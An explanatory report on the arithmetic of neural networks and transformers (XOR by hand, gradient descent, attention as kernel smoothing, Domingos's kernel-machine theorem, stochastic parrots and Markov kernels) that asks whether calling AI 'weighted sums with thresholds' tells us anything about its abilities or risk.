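# Are Neural Networks Only Weighted Averages with Thresholds, and What Would That Tell Us About AI Risk?

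## What a neural network computes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, nearly identical parts called units or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the stored numbers by adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on networks of this kind.

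Because the parts of a neural network are so simple, some people conclude that the whole must be simple too. On this deflationary view, a network is nothing more than operations that average numbers and apply thresholds, and people fear AI because they don't know this. The writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI. A column in Communications of the ACM disputes the history behind that remark but agrees that most current systems work by modelling the statistics of large datasets. A network's operations are easy to work through by hand, and doing so is the quickest way to see what the deflationary view gets right.

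### One unit

A single unit computes

output = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and w is a list of *weights*, one for each input. The *weighted sum* w·x is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. The *bias* b is another stored number, which the unit adds to the weighted sum whatever the inputs are. The *activation function* f turns the total into the output. In the oldest version, f is a step function, so the unit outputs 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The unit therefore outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum is at least −b, so a bias of −2 amounts to a *threshold* of 2.

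Modern networks replace the step with a function that has no sudden jump, because training depends on small changes in a weight making small changes in the output. The sigmoid function rises gradually from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs 0 for any negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Weights can be negative, so an input can count against a verdict as well as for it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a small network that sorts reviews into positive and negative ones, using inputs such as the number of approving words and whether the word "no" occurs. A unit in such a network might put a positive weight on the approving words and a negative weight on "no". Bunescu's lecture slides, *Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, make a biological comparison, describing weights as activating or inhibiting the unit.

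### Exclusive or, by hand

Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 when both are or neither is. Logicians call this function exclusive or, XOR for short. No single unit can compute it. Mukund (2026) gives a short proof, which asks what the weight on x₁ would have to be. When x₂ is 0, switching x₁ from 0 to 1 must raise the output, so the weight must be positive. When x₂ is 1, the same switch must lower the output, so the weight must be negative. It cannot be both. (Mukund's version concerns a unit with no threshold, but a threshold does not rescue it, since a step never goes down as its input goes up.)

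Three units are enough:

- h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
- h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2
- output = 1 if h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.5

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h₁ turns on when at least one input is on, and h₂ turns on when both are. The output unit subtracts the second signal from the first, so it turns on only when exactly one input is on.

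A weighted sum is an average only if the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The units h₁ and h₂ can be rescaled to meet this condition. Both of their weights are 1, and halving the weights and the threshold gives units that behave identically and test whether the average of x₁ and x₂ reaches 0.5 (for h₁) or 1 (for h₂). The output unit has weights 1 and −1, so it computes a difference, which no rescaling can turn into an average. For example, when h₁ and h₂ are both 1, their difference is 0, while any average of them is 1.

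A network that only averages, with non-negative weights and thresholds that only rise (a larger sum never gives a smaller output), cannot compute XOR, however many units and layers it has. Raising one of the network's inputs can never lower the sum in any unit that receives it, so it can never lower the output of that unit or any later one. But XOR requires the final output to drop from 1 to 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ goes from 0 to 1. Such a network could compute XOR if it also received 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ as inputs, but then the subtraction would be done outside the network.

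Taken literally, "weighted averages with thresholds" describes a much weaker system than the neural networks in use. A defender of the deflationary view can say "weighted sums" instead. That change doesn't seem to affect anything important in the view, so the corrected version is the one worth debating.

The thresholds are just as necessary as the negative weight. If the two hidden units (the ones between input and output) keep their biases but lose their thresholds, they pass on x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 2. The difference between these is 1 for every possible input, and the network no longer responds to its inputs at all. The general fact behind this is that layers without thresholds, or some other bend in f, collapse into one. Write W₁ and W₂ for the tables of weights in two successive layers, and b₁ and b₂ for their biases. As Jurafsky and Martin show, the two layers together compute

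W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is a single layer, with weights W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. The same step applies to each additional layer, so without the bend in each unit, a network of a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can.

This small example shaped much of the field's history. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first artificial neuron, a simplified nerve cell that could express statements of logic. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 went further by learning its weights from labelled examples. In *Neural Networks*, Minneker (2026) calls it the first neural architecture that could learn, with a rule that adjusts the weights according to its prediction errors. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out the problem with XOR in 1969. Their criticism of neural models helped turn researchers towards hand-written symbolic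 rules, which dominated AI until roughly the early 1990s. The XOR proof never applied to networks with several layers, but these needed a good training method, and one became widespread only after 1986.

### Training

The XOR network has nine *parameters*, six weights and three biases, and a person can find suitable values with pencil and paper. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, and Jurafsky and Martin say the largest models have many trillions. Nobody could set so many numbers by hand, so developers start from small random values and improve them with a procedure called *gradient descent*.

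The procedure needs a measure of error, called the *loss*. For language models, the task is *next-token prediction*. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the network is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In this example, the loss is about 0.82 if that token was "all" and about 2.53 if it was "that".

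For each parameter, the training program then calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a sigmoid unit has a single input of 2, a weight of 0.5 and no bias, and the correct output is 0. The unit outputs 0.73. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is the error times the input, 0.73 × 2, or about 1.46. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, and the same input now gives an output of 0.67, slightly closer to the correct answer. Training repeats such steps over the whole dataset, which for Llama 3.1 405B was more than 15 trillion tokens.

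In a deep network, the effect of an early weight on the loss is hard to calculate because it passes through every later layer. *Backpropagation* solves this with the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the loss one operation at a time. Jurafsky and Martin demonstrate it on the toy function L = c(a + 2b), with a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, so that L = −10. The slope of L is −2 with respect to a, −4 with respect to b and 5 with respect to c. Raising a or b or reducing c therefore lowers L, and a small change in b has twice the effect of the same change in a. In a language model, the same procedure calculates the slopes for billions of parameters at once.

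This procedure rewards good predictions, however the network arrives at them. To show what a model might learn from text, Jurafsky and Martin use examples such as "The square root of 4 is". A network can lower its loss on this sentence by memorizing the whole phrase or by learning to calculate square roots. The loss on that sentence is the same either way, but the difference would show up on numbers that weren't in the training text.

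### The transformer

The standard arrangement of units in current language models is the *transformer*, which dates from 2017. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives its equations. In outline, text passes through a transformer as follows.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a series of layers, each with two parts. The first part is *attention*, which moves information between positions. The network uses weighted sums to compute three more vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, number by number, and adds the products to get a score for the pair. An operation called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that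 sum to one, so when the network uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values, the result is a true average. Training fixes how the network calculates the attention weights, but the weights themselves depend on the text. Millière and Buckner give the example of the word "it", for which attention can draw on whichever earlier word "it" refers to in that sentence.

The second part of each layer is a small network like the one in the XOR example. At each position separately, it takes weighted sums, applies ReLU, and takes weighted sums again. Each part of the layer adds its result to the position's existing vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

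To write text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. In the example above, if the program picks "all", the network then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A model can use this loop to write out intermediate steps before it answers, a practice known as *chain of thought*.

### Training after prediction

A network that has only learned to continue text is not yet a good assistant. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, an early GPT model received the request "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" and produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable way to continue the text, since lists of exercises look like that. Developers therefore train the network further, in three stages.

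In *instruction tuning*, the model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses. Training on human preferences comes next. One or more models produce two responses to the same prompt, a person or another language model marks the better one, and training makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable. The preferred response may still be poor. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred answer includes the false statement that Americans call all bottled processed foods "smoothies".

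The last stage of training rewards success at tasks. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and adjust the parameters to make responses with correct answers more likely. Because the reward depends on the program's check, training can reinforce a line of reasoning that no person ever wrote down.

The finished network still takes in tokens and gives out probabilities for the next one, and in that sense "it only predicts the next token". But after training on preferences and rewards, those probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a typical document would go on. They have also shifted towards whatever earned approval or solved the problem. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter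 on top of a neutral predictor.

The software around a network also matters. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop. Some of its outputs trigger actions, such as a web search or a command to another program, and the results come back as new input. Jurafsky and Martin describe the technical difference between an agent and an ordinary language model as small, since the developer only adds actions to what the model can generate. Lin points out that although each call to the model is still next-token prediction, the loop as a whole can work as a controller that makes decisions.

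### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who dismisses AI as weighted sums and thresholds usually means more than a description of the arithmetic. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The operations in a neural network are weighted sums and thresholds.
2. What the network learns is therefore only surface statistics, such as which words tend to occur near which others.
3. Its abilities are therefore capped.
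4. The danger from it is therefore small.

The rest of the report covers whether each step follows from the one before. The steps are claims about different things, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The claim that neural networks are only weighted averages with thresholds is about their design, and anyone can check it against the equations. It is close to right if "averages" is changed to "sums", but attention also multiplies together quantities that the network has computed from the text, which a plain unit with fixed weights does not do.

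The claim about surface statistics concerns the values of the weights after training, and a list of the network's operations gives very little information about them. For example, changing the weights of the XOR network's output unit from 1 and −1 to 1 and 0 makes it compute "at least one", and changing them to 0 and 1 makes it compute "both". All three networks consist of weighted sums and thresholds connected in the same way, but they compute different functions. With billions of parameters, the range of possible networks is vastly larger and includes ones that do little except retrieve memorised text. Millière and Buckner propose treating the possibility that a model is like this as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that evidence about the particular model might overturn.

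The claim that abilities are capped concerns performance, which depends on later training, chain of thought and tools as well as on the network. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

How dangerous a neural network is depends partly on things outside it, including what people connect it to and how much they rely on it. Someone could accept that its abilities are limited and still reject the conclusion that it is safe, because a system does not need to be very capable to do harm when millions of people use it. Lin makes a related point about policy, that treating language models as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

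## The case that the description is accurate

Attention is the part of a transformer that looks least like a plain weighted sum, because it computes new weights for every text. It is also the best evidence for the view that neural networks are only weighted averages with thresholds, because statisticians have since 1964 been computing averages whose weights depend on the input.

### Attention as kernel smoothing

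Suppose someone wants to estimate the price of a house from recent sales. The crudest method is to find the most similar house and copy its price. Averaging over several similar houses is usually better, and it helps to give the most similar ones more weight. E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey S. Watson independently proposed a general version of this in 1964. Write x₁ to xₙ for the known cases, y₁ to yₙ for their values, and x₀ for the new case. A *kernel* K is a function that measures how similar two cases are and is never negative. The estimate for the new case is

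Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one, so the result is a true average. The method is called Nadaraya–Watson smoothing or *kernel smoothing*.

In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi shows that attention is the same formula under other names. The query is the new case, the keys are the known cases, and the values are the known cases' values. The kernel is exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k is a key and d is the number of entries in each. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, which is what the fraction in the formula does with this kernel. Shalizi worked this out independently and later found that Tsai, Bai and colleagues had apparently published it first, in *Transformer Dissection* (2019).

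For example, suppose a token's query gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the keys of three tokens. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are 4, 1 and −2 (in a real model each would be a long vector), attention returns their weighted average, about 2.73.

Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Local Linear Attention* that attention exactly matches the 1964 method with a Gaussian kernel, a standard choice, if the model first rescales queries and keys to a fixed length, as some models do. When q and k have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2q·k. A Gaussian kernel exp(−distance²/h) with h = 2√d then equals exp(q·k/√d) times a constant, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum.

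Attention differs from classic kernel smoothing in two ways, though it is still a weighted average. First, mathematicians usually require a kernel to be symmetric, so that x is as similar to y as y is to x. Transformers use different weights to compute queries and keys, so one token can give another a lot of weight and receive little from it. Tsai and colleagues point this out, and report that symmetric kernels did about as well in their experiments on translation and text prediction. The second difference seems to matter more to the method than to the arithmetic. Classic kernel smoothing measures similarity by plain distance, whereas attention learns its measure from the outputs it has to predict, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) emphasises. In the house example, this would mean learning from the sales that the neighbourhood matters more than the colour of the door.

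### What is not averaging

An average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it. If the values are 4, 1 and −2, attention can return 2.73 or −1.9 but never 5. Other parts of the transformer don't have this limit.

Even within attention, the calculation that produces the weights is not an average. Suppose a different text gives the same three values but reverses the scores, to 0, 1 and 2. The result changes from 2.73 to about −0.73, although no parameter has changed. A unit with fixed weights that took those three values as inputs would have given the same output both times.

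A transformer also runs several attention operations, or *heads*, side by side in each layer. It then multiplies their results by a table of learned weights, the output matrix. These weights can be negative or large, so a 2.73 from one head might contribute −8.2 to the next stage. Shalizi observes that this step goes beyond averaging but is still only a linear combination of kernel smoothers. The transformer then adds the result to the position's existing vector and applies a feed-forward network, and neither of these steps is averaging.

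In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied what happens without the feed-forward networks or *skip connections*, which add each result to the existing vector. They proved that if the weights are not too large, the vectors at all positions quickly converge to the same vector as layers are added. In their experiments, this also happened in cases the proof does not cover.

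A toy example shows why repeated averaging makes positions more alike. If three positions hold 4, 1 and −2, and each keeps half of its own number and adds a quarter of each of the other two, the numbers become 1.75, 1 and 0.25. A second round gives about 1.19, 1 and 0.81. The gap between the largest and the smallest shrinks from 6 to 1.5 to 0.375, and after a few more rounds the three numbers are nearly identical. Attention converges even faster, because as the vectors become more alike, so do the scores, which makes the weights more even.

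A transformer language model that did nothing but average would hardly work at all, because it would lose the difference between one word and the next. Dong and colleagues found that skip connections do most to prevent this loss, since they let information bypass the averaging, and that feed-forward networks slow it down. The accurate description is that a transformer consists of weighted sums, thresholds, and averages whose weights depend on the text. That is still a short list of simple operations, and theorists take it seriously. The results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey compare whole transformers with circuits built from logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote.

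### Averaging over the training data

One problem with the slogan is that "average" could mean three things. It could mean an average over a unit's inputs, which is usually wrong because some weights are negative. It could mean an average over the tokens in the current text, which is right for attention. Or it could mean an average over the training data, so that a model answers a question by blending the most similar examples it has seen.

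People who say that AI only averages often seem to mean that it averages over its training data, which is the meaning that would matter most for what AI can do. But this doesn't follow from how attention works. When a chatbot answers a question, attention averages over the tokens of the conversation, and the training data is no longer there. Shalizi considers a simple recipe for a language model: find the passages in the training data that resemble the current text, see which words came next, and pick one accordingly. He says one problem with this recipe is that the model does not keep the training data. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on about 37 tokens of text for every parameter.

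A theorem nevertheless connects a model's answers to its training examples. The theorem, from *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020), covers any model trained by gradient descent, whatever its architecture. A *kernel machine* compares a new input with stored training examples and outputs a weighted sum of the similarities, plus a constant. Unlike in kernel smoothing, the weights need not be positive or sum to one.

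The proof follows from how training works. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and ∇f(x) for its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to the parameters. One small training step of size ε changes the output by approximately

−ε Σᵢ Lᵢ′ ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and Lᵢ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output on example i. The product ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ) is a measure of similarity: it is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives the final output as the initial output plus a contribution from every training example. Domingos calls the accumulated similarity the *path kernel*.

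A single unit with one weight, no bias and no threshold shows how training combines the effects of examples. Its output is wx, so its gradient with respect to w is x. The weight starts at 0, and the unit trains for one step of size 0.1 on two examples, an input of 2 with a correct output of 3 and an input of 1 with a correct output of −1, using half the squared error as the loss. The examples move the weight by 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1, so it ends up at 0.5. For a new input of 5, the output is 2.5. Comparing the new input with each example gives the same number: 0.1 × 3 × (2 × 5) = 3 from the first plus 0.1 × (−1) × (1 × 5) = −0.5 from the second. The weight contains the sum of the examples' effects, though the unit has stored neither example. Domingos calls the weights of a network "a superposition of the training examples".

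Domingos says that kernel machines simply memorise the data and use it for prediction, and that his result casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new ways of representing their data. He also thinks it explains why networks often become unreliable on inputs far from their training examples. If he is right, the deflationary view describes what networks learn as well as the arithmetic they perform.

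The theorem has some technical limits:

- In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has a fixed coefficient. In Domingos's version the coefficients depend on the new input, as he acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret, and note that the weights need not be positive. So even here, "average" is the wrong word.
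- The proof assumes infinitely small training steps. Domingos considers this a good approximation in practice. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, measured the difference and found that it causes significant error at realistic step sizes.
- Real training uses random batches of examples and more elaborate update rules. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the result to several of these, including the widely used Adam, but their version concerns the expected output and assumes smoother activation functions than ReLU.

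Later work has removed some of these limits. Bell and colleagues derived an exact version of Domingos's theorem for classifiers trained with ordinary finite steps, under certain conditions on the loss and the starting point, and checked it on small image networks. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a correction for the curvature of the loss, which changes how much each training example contributes. Something like the theorem seems to be true of the networks people use.

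If the one-weight unit is trained until it fits two examples of doubling, 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, its weight ends up at 2, and it will correctly double 1,000,000. It has learned a rule that holds for every number, yet it is still a kernel machine in exactly Domingos's sense, because its output is a weighted sum of similarities to the two training examples. Being a kernel machine therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning a rule. Since the theorem covers every model trained by gradient descent, it can't be used to distinguish models that have learned a rule from those that have memorised their examples.

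Most of the work is hidden in the word "similar". Domingos himself points out that inputs can be far apart in the ordinary sense and close together by the path kernel's measure, such as all the peaks of a sine wave. The measure also depends on the network's parameters, so it changes as the network learns. There is a theoretical case in which it stays fixed, that of infinitely wide networks. Guo and colleagues say that the best real networks consistently do better than the corresponding fixed kernels by a large margin, which suggests that learning the measure of similarity matters a great deal. (They still favour a description of learning as a kind of memory, in which the network stores information from its examples and retrieves it by learned similarity.)

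Experiments partly support Domingos. Courtois and colleagues trained networks on increasingly difficult problems. On the simplest ones, the networks learned the task perfectly, and the kernel helped to explain how. On harder ones, such as recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on inputs too different from the training examples. Domingos would predict these failures, but the theorem applies equally well to the networks that succeeded on the simple problems. We have to study a large language model itself to find out whether it is like the networks that succeeded or the ones that failed.

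### What the description is good for

The kernel description is useful even if it doesn't settle what a network can do, partly because it replaces names that suggest too much. Shalizi objects to "attention" because human attention is selective and depends on the person's state, while softmax attention gives some weight to every available token and depends only on similarity. He cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's complaint about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming parts of a program after the mental abilities programmers hope it has. The formula should be a good corrective for anyone who believes that a model must be a bit like a mind because it has attention.

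Engineers can also use the formula to draw on decades of statistics. Kernel smoothing is known to do badly at the edge of the data, where all the neighbours are on one side. Suppose the true values rise steadily, 8, 9, 10, and the new case coincides with the last one. With weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the smoothed estimate is about 9.6, because the lower neighbours pull it down and there are no higher ones to offset them. Statisticians solve this by fitting a line near the new case instead of taking an average, which here gives 10. Zuo and colleagues built an attention mechanism on this principle. It outperformed strong alternatives on tests of learning from examples in the input, but required more computation. Its weights on the values can be negative, so it is no longer an average. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) also starts from the kernel formula, and examines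 the effect of replacing the Gaussian kernel, which gives every token some weight.

The individual weights of an attention head may be an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets. For example, doubling all the numbers in the queries and halving all the numbers in the keys leaves every score unchanged. Shalizi makes the general point that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same predictions.

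Shalizi still finds language models impressive. Under the heading "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" vs. "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!", he says that a large and able group of researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like today's language models. He finds it humbling that a key step was something statisticians had been doing for decades, and wonders what else they have missed about tools they thought they understood. He makes the same comparison for Markov models, an old way of predicting the next word from a limited stretch of text.

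Shalizi is not an AI enthusiast either, and in the same notes he dismisses predictions of a godlike AI as a millenarian cult. But he treats the simplicity of the mechanism as a reason to reconsider one's opinion of simple mechanisms. Someone who reasons "it's just kernel smoothing, so it can't do much" is relying on an estimate of what kernel smoothing can do that was made before anyone had built it into networks of this size.

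### Whether knowing the parts is understanding

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that if the mechanism is so simple and well documented, scientists should stop saying that nobody understands how neural networks work. "Mysterianism" is the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues think that applying it to an engineered system is inappropriate at best and malicious at worst, and that it helps to sell AI by mystifying it.

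Guest and colleagues give three reasons for saying that people understand these networks. People know the structure because they designed and built it, they know what the networks are for, and they know which mathematical function a network is supposed to approximate, the one that takes the training inputs to the desired outputs. Experts also understand pendulums and databases, even though these, like neural networks, do things their makers can't predict or control. Guest and colleagues add that a sigmoid unit does the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that nobody finds mysterious, and they ask why hundreds or thousands of such units should be any different. On their account, the part people don't understand is the data that a network has compressed and stored.

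A system can be hard to predict even when we understand it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, moves chaotically, but it would be odd to say that physicists don't understand it because they can't say where it will be in a minute. The argument that we understand a network because we understand a single unit is weaker. Someone could know everything about one unit, including the proof that it can't compute XOR, and still have to work out that three units can. For XOR, they can check this with a four-row table. For a language model, a developer can record every multiplication, but a list of many billions of multiplications doesn't yet explain why the model gave a particular answer.

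The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the task a system performs, the procedure it uses to perform the task, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. The things Guest and colleagues list as known concern the task and the machinery. In a neural network, the procedure comes from training, not from the designers.

Suppose two chess networks have the same architecture and training task, and do equally well against ordinary opponents. One relies on a huge stock of memorised positions, and the other calculates three moves ahead. An opponent could beat the first by steering the game into strange positions. That might not work against the second, but a trap that takes four moves to close might. Everything on Guest and colleagues' list is the same for both networks, so the list would not help the opponent choose between these strategies.

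The training data specifies the desired output only for the inputs it contains, so it does not fully define the function that a network is "supposed to approximate". The network's output for any other input depends on the procedure it has learned, and for a chatbot or a chess program most inputs of interest are new.

Even if the unknown part is only the data, as Guest and colleagues say, a network could still contain procedures, because one way to compress data is to store a procedure that reproduces it. Ted Chiang, a writer who would rather call AI "applied statistics", gave the example in 2023 of a file containing a million sums. The best way to compress it would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and store a calculator program. A network that had compressed its data this way would contain a procedure for doing sums, even if one called it stored data.

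Much of the disagreement is about the word "understand", which has two reasonable uses here. People understand neural networks completely if that means knowing the parts and how they fit together, but if it means knowing which procedure a particular network uses, they understand some small networks well and large ones only in places. Guest and colleagues are right that this ignorance is not evidence of anything mind-like, and that nothing in principle prevents people from reducing it. The learned procedures may also turn out to be mostly retrieval. But Guest and colleagues also hold that neural networks can provide only correlations. That is a claim about what training has produced, and the fact that people designed the parts is not evidence for it.

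## The case that such a machine can only match patterns

People who hold that neural networks learn only correlations often call language models "stochastic parrots". Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), when the best-known language models were BERT and GPT-3. Researchers have since put the argument in mathematical form and tried to test it by checking how consistent models' answers are.

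### Stochastic parrots

Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. They say it combines these forms according to probabilities (hence "stochastic", which means random), without reference to meaning.

Their argument starts from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The training text contains only the forms, so a model that learns from it has no access to the meanings. If the model does well on a test of language understanding, it must have done so by manipulating forms. For example, if the right answers in a test happen to contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can score well by looking for "not". Bender and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed such accidental cues and showed that models had been relying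 on them.

Bender and colleagues think a language model's output seems to make sense because readers supply the sense themselves. People automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and something to say, even when there is no writer. On this account, a language model produces text without any intention to communicate and without any model of the world or the reader.

The weakest step in the argument seems to be the inference from the training data to the model. A table of tide heights doesn't include the Moon's position, but a program that predicts the heights well for years ahead has to track that position in some form. The same could be true of text, and whether a language model has learned anything comparable depends on what is inside it. Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that internal evidence makes the parrot picture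 increasingly untenable. The premise about training data is also dated, because many current models take in images as well as text, and developers reward them for answers that a program has checked, so their training includes some information about whether a text is correct. None of this gives a model an intention to communicate, which is a separate part of the claim.

Most of the 2021 paper is about harm. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one transformer, including an automated search for its design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They argue that text from the internet overrepresents some groups, that models learn those groups' prejudices from it, and that developers collect more of it than anyone can document. They also worry about fluent text that nobody is accountable for. In one of their examples, Israeli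 police arrested a Palestinian man after a program translated "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them" in Hebrew. In another, an extremist group uses a model to fill its message boards with posts that seem to come from supporters.

Bender and colleagues argue that the models are dangerous partly because they lack understanding. Quoting "stochastic parrots" to show that AI is harmless therefore goes against the paper's main argument.

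### Language models as Markov kernels

The simplest machine that could fairly be called a "parrot" is an n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows a given short sequence of words. If "dog" follows "The best pet is a" more often than "cat" does in the training text, the model gives "dog" a higher probability. Beckmann and Queloz describe the view they oppose as holding that today's language models still do this, only on an unprecedented scale. An extreme case is Blockhead, a system the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It stores a huge table of inputs with a reply for each.

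*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives a more careful version of the argument that does not depend on a table. In a *Markov process*, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A language model fits this definition if we take its state to be the text in its *context window*, which holds at most a fixed number L of tokens. The model is then a *Markov kernel* κ, a function that takes a context x and returns a probability distribution κ(·|x) over the next token. The same κ applies at every step, and once the text grows past L tokens, the oldest ones drop out of the window. Because its output depends on at most the last L tokens, the model is a *finite-order* Markov model.

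Writing out intermediate steps doesn't change this, because a chain of thought is more text from the same kernel. Suppose the program always picks the most probable token, and "sat" is the most probable one after "The cat". The model then produces the same continuation whether a person typed "The cat sat" or typed only "The cat" and the model added "sat".

Højer then asks what reasoning could mean in such a system. Most of the definitions he collects describe it as thinking about something logically and systematically. A kernel's closest equivalent is *invariance*, meaning that its output stays the same when the input changes in ways that make no logical difference. He proposes two ways to measure it.

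*Transformation invariance* concerns changes to the wording. Let T be a set of changes that preserve the logic of a text, such as swapping one person's name for another. A model is approximately invariant under T if, for every change t in T,

V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε_T

Here V is the total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, suppose a model answers a question about Anna's apples with "8" (probability 0.9) or "7" (0.1), and the same question about Ben's apples with "8" (0.7) or "7" (0.3). The distance is 0.2, so ε_T is at least 0.2 for this model. A perfectly consistent model would have an ε_T of 0.

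*Inferential invariance* concerns rules of logic. Let r be a rule such as modus ponens, which allows one to conclude Q from "if P then Q" and "P". For all premises x and conclusions y that the rule connects, the model should satisfy

κ(y|x) ≥ 1 − δ_r

Suppose a model's input is "If it is raining, the street is wet. It is raining. So the street is" and the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.96. Then δ_r is at least 0.04.

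Højer mainly argues that nothing in a language model pushes ε_T or δ_r to zero. Training rewards the model for matching the probabilities of its training text. Where the text follows logical rules, the model will tend to follow them too, but only as one regularity among others and with no guarantee. He points out that the apparent reasoning depends heavily on the right data, since developers now train models on large numbers of worked solutions. He also cites an experiment in which nonsensical chains of thought still improved performance on certain tasks. He would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample.

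The two measures are useful, but they also count some harmless variation. Rewording a question might lead a model to begin its reply with "The answer is 8" instead of "8". The distance between the two distributions would then be large, although the answer is the same. The measures work best when the answer has to take a fixed form.

### How much the Markov argument proves

"Finite-order Markov model" sounds like a description of something small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible full contexts is

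100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000

For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so Blockhead could not be physically built. The training text of Llama 3.1 405B has about 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and provides at most one context per token. Almost any long text that a user types is therefore new to the model, and a table of counts would have no entry for it.

The important question is how the network generalizes from contexts it has seen to new ones. Shalizi points out that language models are finite-order Markov models, and describes this generalization as a complicated kind of implicit smoothing across contexts. The smoothing might rely on shared words or on something like a procedure for addition, and either would give a Markov kernel.

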